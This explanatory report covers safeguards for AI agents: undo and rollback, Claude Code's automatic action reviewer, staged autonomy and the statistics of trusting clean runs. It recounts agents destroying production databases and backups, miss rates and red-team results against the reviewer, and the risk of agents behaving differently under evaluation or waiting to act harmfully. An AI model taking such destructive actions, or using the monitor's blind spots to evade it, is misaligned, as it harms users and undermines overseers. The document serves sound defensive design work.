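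Some experienced developers plan without a plan-only mode. Ronacher never got used to Claude Code's, partly because an early version kept asking for permissions it already had. Instead, Ronacher has the agent ask clarifying questions, answers them in a text editor, and revises a Markdown file with the agent until the approach looks right. In December 2025, Ronacher noted that the coding agent pi had no plan mode and that Amp, another coding agent, was removing its own. A shared file helps the developer and agent agree on an approach, but it doesn't stop the agent from making changes, so it suits work that is easy to reverse.

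### Acting first and undoing mistakes

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposal. Their software ran an agent's action first and then let the user keep or undo it. If an action could not be undone, the software limited the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. They published a design and working software, but no measurements of how often the undo succeeded.

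The simplest of the four common ways to undo an agent's work is version control, which can restore any saved version of a project's files. GoEX used Git for this and confined the agent to the folder that Git was tracking, because Git can't restore anything outside it. Undoing can also destroy the developer's work, because the command `git reset --hard` discards all uncommitted edits to tracked files, not just the agent's.

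A snapshot is a copy of a file, disk or database at one moment. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the snapshot erased the later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

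Another way to undo an action is to roll back a database transaction. GoEX could hold a transaction open until the user decided, which guaranteed that the change could be undone but made other users wait. It could also commit immediately and have the model write a reverse command, which GoEX tested on a small mock database that the model also wrote. If the model forgot that deleting test accounts would also delete their orders, it could leave the orders out of both the reverse command and the test. A reverse command also can't restore 4,870 deleted orders unless someone saved them first.

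A compensating action offsets an earlier action without erasing it. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use with agents to the "saga" pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. Each step of a long job has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs those actions in reverse order. For example, an agent that books a flight and then can't find a hotel would cancel the flight, although the airline might keep a fee. *POLAR*'s system works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a reviewer can check them before approving the action.

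### A test of undoing and trying again

STRATUS uses undo to let agents experiment on a broken service. Each attempt at a repair has four steps:

1. The software records the current state.
2. An agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent can make changes.
3. The software calculates how bad the fault now is, as w₁A + w₂V + w₃L. A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights set how much each matters.
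4. If the score is no higher than before the attempt, the changes stay. Otherwise, the software reverses them, starting with the most recent.

The score may rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 while the service is stopped, then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade stays. A faulty upgrade leaves the score at 30, and undoing it returns the score to 15.

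The software blocks destructive actions it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

The researchers compared the full system with two weaker versions on the same 13 problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15%) | 1 minute |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 (23%) | 20 minutes |
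| Several attempts, undoing each failed one | 9 (69%) | 14 minutes |

Retrying without undo solved only one extra problem, probably because each failed repair left the service harder to fix. This is good evidence that undo can make an agent more successful as well as safer, but the test was small and used GPT-4o. A current model would probably solve more problems on the first attempt. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine, but in eight problems it took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when a program restarted, whereas many real faults would come back.

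The score can also miss damage. A repair that silently corrupted customer records might not change any of the three counts, so the software would keep it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with very little from agents in real use.

Undoing an action also doesn't correct the reasoning behind it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that addresses this by restoring the agent's conversation and environment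 together while keeping a record of the failed attempt.

### What undo can't restore

Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't take back leaked customer records. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. The labels are a rough draft made with AI help. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

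The same action may be reversible on one computer but not on another. In tests with three browsers, reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text from a richer editor.

Payments are hard to undo because a refund may depend on the recipient's cooperation. Restoring the agent to an earlier state can also cause a second payment, because the agent may lose its record of the first. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a unique key, so that the payment service can reject a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes its request again each time, so the new key may not match the old one. The harness should therefore keep its record of payments somewhere that a restore doesn't change.

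Backups don't protect data from an agent that can delete them too. The Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with one request because both were on the same volume, as Crane complained in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway, the hosting company, also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that it now delays deleting customers' backups as well as their data.

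Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes a similar loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a website, but Terraform's records were still on an old computer. Without them, Terraform began creating duplicates of systems that were already live. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it the old records for comparison. The agent loaded those records, which described a live platform for online courses, and ran `terraform destroy`. This deleted the platform, its database and the automatic backups.

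Amazon found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that it works. Grigorev also reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands personally.

### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

The agent said that removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop the destruction. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't receive such explanations, and it now blocks `terraform destroy` by default.

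Claude Code decides what to do with each action in a fixed order, apart from some special cases:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
2. It allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Edits can skip the review because developers can inspect them through version control.
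3. It sends everything else to the automatic reviewer, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

The automatic reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages so that they can't sway the reviewer towards a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because these may contain prompt injections. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload a list of passwords to a website, and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer has enough reason to block the upload without reading the file, because the user didn't ask for any passwords to be uploaded.

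In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach when it was also shown the agent's messages and tool results. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design leaves out tool results, so if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

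The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and is told to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons about the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A user can also approve the action but has to be specific. For example, to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, the user has to name the branch, not just say "You can force-push."

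After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, if nobody was there to ask, it would end the run. According to Anthropic's late-2026 documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A team that leaves agents running overnight should check the log for repeated blocks, since they no longer end the run.

### How well the automatic reviewer works

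Anthropic's results come from several different tests.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed 5.7% |
| August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | Blocked 89% |
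| August 2026 | Real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, compared with 6.3% under manual approval |

The reviewer missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a test of 52 real actions and 11% in a test of planted commands, but this doesn't show that it improved between March and August. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the real actions were harder to judge because the user had often said something that resembled permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for real actions could also plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

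The automatic reviewer and the paid testers can be compared directly on the planted commands, and the testers caught far fewer. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding a distracted person to an automatic reviewer therefore helps very little, though a careful person who knows the system might help much more.

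The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade each session and counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But it examined only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and it didn't assign sessions to the two modes at random. Some users switch auto mode off for their riskiest work, which alone could make manual sessions look more dangerous. An engineer at the software company Gusto, for example, told Vorwerck about switching it off for live infrastructure and checking each action by hand.

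Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

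Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Several customers in Vorwerck's article also keep messages to other people out of auto mode. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages.

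### Choosing a safeguard

An automatic reviewer is most useful for frequent actions that are individually low-risk, because it can check all of them with little effort. Under the earlier cost model, asking a person is worthwhile when the possible loss is large and the preview would reveal the error. Undo is best when a team has tested it and nothing leaves the team's control.

Waghmare and Sufi similarly suggest letting an agent act alone if the earlier state can be fully restored, asking a person about each action that is hard to recover from, and never letting an agent take an irreversible action by itself. The table applies these principles to common tasks.

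| Kind of action | Safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a typo in a file under version control | Undo | Reversing the edit is quicker than approving a plan |
| Redesigning a large part of a program | Prose plan, then undo | The approach needs a person's judgement, but the edits are reversible |
| Installing software or running tests on a developer's machine | Automatic review, in a sandbox | There are too many commands for a person to read closely |
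| Repairing a failing service overnight | Undo, automatic review and a health check | Waiting is costly, and the first repair often fails |
| Deleting database records | Computed preview, personal approval and a saved copy | The preview shows what will go, and the copy covers mistakes |
| Changing live infrastructure | Computed preview, personal approval and backups the agent can't reach | One command can remove both a system and its ordinary backups |
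| Making small, routine refunds | Automatic review and a fixed spending limit | The limit caps the loss |
| Making a large payment | Preview of the amount and recipient, with personal approval | The money may not come back |
| Emailing customers | Preview of the text and recipients, with personal approval | Nobody can unsend the message |
| Sending confidential data outside the organisation | Block the agent and have a person send it if necessary | No undo can make the data secret again |

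## How should an agent move from proposing actions to taking them alone?

The right safeguard for an action can change as a team learns how well an agent handles it. A team might need to approve an agent's first server restart but waste time approving its thousandth. Under staged autonomy, it is hard to know how much evidence justifies removing an approval, because a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems.

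### Four stages

Suppose an IT department wants an agent to close the accounts of employees who leave. For each one, somebody has to disable the login, transfer the person's files to a manager and delete the mailbox. The agent could take over this work in four stages:

1. **Proposal.** The agent lists what it would disable, transfer and delete, and the IT staff do the work themselves.
2. **Plan approval.** The staff check the list, and the agent carries it out once they approve.
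3. **Approval of irreversible steps.** The agent disables the login and transfers the files without asking, but needs approval to delete the mailbox.
4. **Monitored autonomy.** The agent does everything alone. The staff watch a log, check a sample of the results and can stop the agent at any time.

The proposal stage produces the best evidence if staff decide what to do before they see the agent's proposed actions. If they see them first, they may copy the agent's mistakes, and their agreement will then be weak evidence that the agent is right.

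Letting an agent act alone under monitoring often depends on making the action safer rather than trusting the agent more. If a company keeps deleted mailboxes for 30 days, for example, its staff can reverse a wrong deletion, so an automatic reviewer may be enough of a check. Some actions, such as large payments, may never become safe enough for the agent to take alone.

### Comparison with established scales

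People usually trace such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for controlling undersea equipment remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it acts if a person approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving people at all.

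In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so one number can't describe the whole system. An agent in plan-only mode is highly automated in gathering and analysing information but barely automated in carrying out actions.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a similar split at Google, where agents help keep its services running. At level L1, software monitors the service and investigates faults. At L2, it also makes repairs, but a person has to approve them first. At L3, it can approve its own repairs in well-defined cases, and at L4 it manages whole incidents, including ones that take several unplanned steps.

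*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classifies agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

| Stage | Ten-level scale | User's role | Google's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 4 | Operator | L1 |
| Plan approval | 5 | Collaborator or consultant | L2 |
| Approval of irreversible steps | 5 for those steps, 7 for the rest | Approver | L2 for those steps, L3 for the rest |
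| Monitored autonomy | 7 | Between approver and observer | L3 or L4 |

The matches are rough. For example, a collaborator does part of the work, which none of the four stages requires. An observer can only read the log or press an emergency off-switch, while the IT staff in the example can also correct the agent and let it continue.

Level 6 on the older scale, which has no row in the table, gives a person a limited time to veto an action before it happens. The agent might announce at noon that it will delete a mailbox at 5 p.m. unless someone objects. This keeps work from waiting overnight for approval, but if nobody objects, nobody can tell afterwards whether the person agreed or never read the message.

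Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make an excellent agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one work alone on a simple task. A better model is therefore not enough reason to skip a stage between proposing actions and taking them alone.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent has closed 300 accounts without a failure. If each closure independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance of 300 clean closures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. An agent that failed at least 1% of the time would therefore produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

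After n clean runs, the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. The agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 runs aren't enough to show it.

This assumes that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a share d of them, the record limits only the rate of noticed failures, p·d, and the bound on all failures becomes 3/(n·d). In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If reviewers notice failures at that rate, the failure rate could be as high as about 7% even after 300 apparently clean runs.

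The table gives the number of apparently clean runs needed for three different bounds.

| Bound on the failure rate | Every failure noticed | 60% noticed | 13.6% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 440 |
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 22,000 |

Three hundred runs that a reviewer glances at provide about as much evidence as 41 that someone checks properly. A team with limited time would learn more by thoroughly checking 60 randomly chosen results. It can also estimate d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many they find. However, there may be some failures that no reviewer can see, no matter how many runs the team does.

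The runs also have to be independent. If 280 of the 300 employees left in one round of layoffs, with the same contract and the same type of account, the agent has handled one situation many times. It may still fail with a contractor who shares a mailbox.

Restarting the count of clean runs after each failure can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. An agent that fails 1 run in 100 will produce 300 clean runs in a row by luck after about 1,900 runs on average. Earlier failures still count unless someone has fixed their cause. With one failure in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

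### What the count leaves out

Many teams will have a record of which actions people approved rather than which succeeded, and people often approve requests they haven't read. Favourable ratings can mislead too. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that engineers on one Microsoft team responded positively to 89% of an agent's explanations of what caused incidents. This suggests the explanations were useful, but engineers could also respond positively to a convincing wrong explanation.

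Google scores its agents more strictly. A proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the repair that experts have confirmed, down to the exact program and version, so "roll back the latest release" is too vague. However, Google collects many of the confirmed answers by having software suggest what the engineer did, which the engineer then accepts, changes or rejects. An engineer who is tired after an outage might accept a suggestion that is only nearly right.

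Even a perfect count of failures can miss a rare disaster. Suppose an agent destroys something worth $2 million once in every 5,000 runs. These accidents cost the company an average of $400 per run, but the agent has a 94% chance of completing 300 runs without one. Showing that such an accident happens less than once in a million runs would take three million clean runs.

For actions that could do that much damage, the team has to limit the damage instead of relying on a count of successes. A spending cap and a backup the agent can't reach both work from the first day.

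### Why permission should widen by type of action

An agent's record is evidence only about the kinds of action it contains. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, estimated that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. If a company's agent had the same mix, 1,000 actions without a failure would include about eight irreversible ones. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% for all actions together, but 31% for irreversible actions, because the record contains so few of them. If the company then let the agent take every kind of action alone, it would be relying on hundreds of file edits as evidence about deletions.

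Dayos, a business automation company, lets an agent handle some types of IT requests alone but not others, according to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary of Singapore's guidance. Dayos rates each type by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically oversee it. The agent resets passwords alone, with biweekly audits. For moderately risky requests, it proposes a fix and waits for approval. It can't change anyone's access permissions at all.

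An action type should specify the action's target and size as well as its name. Resetting a password is usually harmless, but resetting an administrator's password for an impostor could be very serious, so a company might not let the agent reset administrators' passwords alone. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that the available checks matter more than the name of the task. A change to payment software that has strong tests and is easy to undo can justify more autonomy than automated documentation that nobody can check against an agreed answer.

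An agent's permissions can also be set separately from its autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme that can limit the value of what an agent proposes, even when the agent can only make proposals. A refund agent, for example, might be allowed only to propose refunds, and only up to $500. The scheme's top level is for agents that can pass some of their authority to other agents. Making this a separate level is sensible because a good record of restarting servers is weak evidence that an agent can supervise others well.

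A team can divide actions too finely. If it defines 50 types and requires 300 clean runs of each, it needs 15,000 runs, and some rare types will never qualify. It can reasonably group actions that would fail for the same reasons and cause similar damage. It also has to consider how permissions combine, because some that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as with the accountant who could suddenly read the payroll.

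### When to promote an agent

A team can use the earlier cost model to estimate how low the failure rate should be before an agent acts alone. In that example, a review cost about $7 including false alarms, the reviewer caught 60% of errors, and catching one saved $4,950. At failure rates below about 0.24%, the review costs more than it saves. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 1,300 runs with no errors found if someone checked every result carefully, or about 2,100 if the only check was the same reviewer. If a mistake would cost only $50, the review would rarely be worth paying for, and the team could skip it almost from the beginning.

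The number of runs is only one of the criteria. The table suggests what a team might require before each change.

| Decision | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Let the agent carry out approved plans | Its proposals match what staff decided independently, and its previews match the real effects |
| Stop approving reversible steps | The failure rate for this type of action is below a limit set in advance, and someone has tested the undo |
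| Let the agent act alone | One bad action can't cause more than a tolerable loss, monitoring detects planted failures, and someone has tested the stop button |
| Restore approvals | A serious side effect that nobody approved, a failure rate above the limit, or broken monitoring |

Osmani recommends writing down the measures beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one later. Useful measures include the share of defects that get past all checks, the amount of rework and the time people spend reviewing each accepted change. A sudden fall in review time could mean that the agent's work has become clearer or that reviewers have stopped reading it.

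In software development, Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* recommends beginning each session with an approved plan. Once a team has a good test suite and rules that block unsafe actions, it can let the agent make routine edits without asking for approval. Anthropic limits this to work that is precisely specified, involves code the tests already cover, and could do little damage if it went wrong. It suggests measuring, among other things, how often the finished code matches the approved plan.

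### When to demote an agent

A team should be much quicker to restore approval requirements than to remove them. Collecting 1,300 clean runs may take months, but one serious failure is a good reason to require approval again until someone finds the cause. The team can add minor failures to the count without restoring approval.

Google's software sends an agent's proposed action to a person for approval if it detects a higher risk or something unusual in the system, even if the agent could normally act alone. For example, directing traffic away from a group of servers might be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the busiest hour, when the other servers have no spare capacity. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every action in progress, block new ones or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval.

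Part of an agent's record should also stop counting when its model, tools or task change. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent or its surroundings, such as gaining a tool that can alter a database, could invalidate the certificate. Renewal would be faster after a minor update.

If the IT department switches to a new model, its backups, spending limits and the harness's block on unapproved deletions still work. The old failure rate is much less useful, because it describes a different model. Before letting the new model act, the department can have it propose actions for a few hundred past cases and compare its proposals with the known right answers. Locking the model version in the harness prevents a supplier's update from changing the agent without anyone noticing.

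Reducing an agent's autonomy also requires people who can still do its work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google think it is counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the volume of work, and expect engineers to design safeguards instead. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, wants people who use agents to keep their basic skills, according to its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Google's position is reasonable for routine faults, but its engineers are supposed to press the Red Button during catastrophic, complicated outages. They would then have to handle the hardest incidents with little recent practice. Regular drills without the agent would reduce that risk.

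### A rollout at Google

Google's AI Operator is one of the better-documented cases of an operations agent moving from needing approval to acting alone. When an alert signals a fault, it responds first. It investigates several possible causes at once, chooses a repair, and waits to see whether the alert clears. If the fault remains, it investigates again, and if it can't find the cause, it hands the incident and its notes to an engineer.

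Google had evidence that AI help was worthwhile even before the AI could act alone. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-generated theory of what had gone wrong cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%, with engineers still making every change themselves.

An agent that can make repairs starts at L2, where a person approves each repair. It can move to L3 only for specific, limited situations, after its proposals have matched the expert-confirmed answers often enough to be statistically significant. AI Operator now repairs minor incidents by itself but still needs approval for critical operations, so it works at two levels.

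The agent can't change the live system directly at either level. A separate program receives its request, does a dry run, confirms that the repair relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting actions. Google requires every system its agents use to support dry runs. The dry runs therefore continue even when the agent no longer needs approval, and software checks the results.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't give a failure rate or a threshold for promotion, or describe any demotions. Their account is good evidence that a large company can build such a system, but much weaker evidence that the promotions were justified.

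Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has similar modes. Microsoft explains that in review mode it proposes actions and waits for approval, while in autonomous mode it carries out kinds of action that someone has approved in advance, such as restarting an unhealthy service. AbdulAziz reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously within Microsoft in nine months, but doesn't explain how teams decided to stop reviewing its actions.

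### How developers loosen their supervision

Individual users seldom follow such a formal process. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

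Anthropic infers that experienced users replace approval with monitoring. This is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. But users often interrupted for mundane reasons. They most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study doesn't establish how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed.

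The change may also have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred. People who had a bad experience may have left before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remained were presumably happy with the agent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Among companies using Anthropic's models in their own software, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This is understandable, because long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one, but complexity is a poor reason to remove a check. Claude partly compensated by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

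Full automatic approval also covers every kind of action the agent can take. A user who turns it on after watching the agent edit files for months is letting it run its first deletion without asking.

### What governments recommend

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend giving an agent limited access at first and widening it in phases. Continuous evaluation should determine when to expand the agent's role and when to reduce its autonomy after failures. The agencies also want a person to approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

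They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. An organisation that followed this advice strictly could let an agent sort routine requests alone, but would never let it manage payroll. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described low-risk uses as the starting point for expanding an agent's autonomy, which leaves more room for later stages.

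IMDA likewise recommends a gradual rollout and human approval before irreversible actions, including payments and messages. It also advises organisations to audit how well their human approvals work, which would let them estimate d.

GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, rolled out coding agents in stages. At first, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. According to Rajah & Tann, GovTech used this period to set up central logging, test the agents against attacks and reduce the burden on the people approving actions.

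The guidance is advisory and does not specify a required number of successful runs or an acceptable failure rate. That is probably right, since a threshold suitable for password resets would be far too lax for payments, but it means each organisation has to work out its own thresholds.

### Does supervised success predict unsupervised success?

This evidence may not show how an agent will act alone, because it was gathered while people were approving the agent's plans. Reviewers correct some mistakes before the agent can make them, so the good record belongs partly to them. People may also give the agent longer and harder tasks once they stop supervising it, and the agent itself may act differently. The six agencies warn that agents can change their behaviour under evaluation, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some models attacked in circumstances where they would have said that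 attacking was wrong.

The team should record the agent's original proposals and score them as they were before reviewers corrected them, so that it doesn't credit the agent with the reviewers' work. Better records aren't enough on their own, so the team also needs to try the agent without supervision on a small scale.

The IT department could have the harness choose one in ten routine account closures at random and let the agent complete them without approval. Someone would then check all of those closures, along with an equal number of the agent's original proposals from the group that went through approval. Because the choice is random, the two groups should contain equally difficult cases. With 300 in each group, a rise in failures from 1% to 5% would probably be visible. A rise from 1% to 2% would not, so the department has to limit the trial to actions it can undo.

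After the trial, spot checks can continue indefinitely. If the harness selects the sample only after the agent has finished, the agent can't tell which actions will be checked. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of actions and recognises 90% of the bad ones. If the agent repeats a bad action 50 times, the auditor has about a 90% chance of catching it at least once. For a single bad action, the chance is only 4.5%, and the check comes after the damage has happened.

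Trials and spot checks work well against the risk that an agent becomes careless when nobody approves its work, but poorly against the risk that it might behave well for months and then do one very harmful thing when the opportunity arises. Only limits on what the agent can do help with the second risk, and the six agencies recommend that no agent be able to change its own limits.
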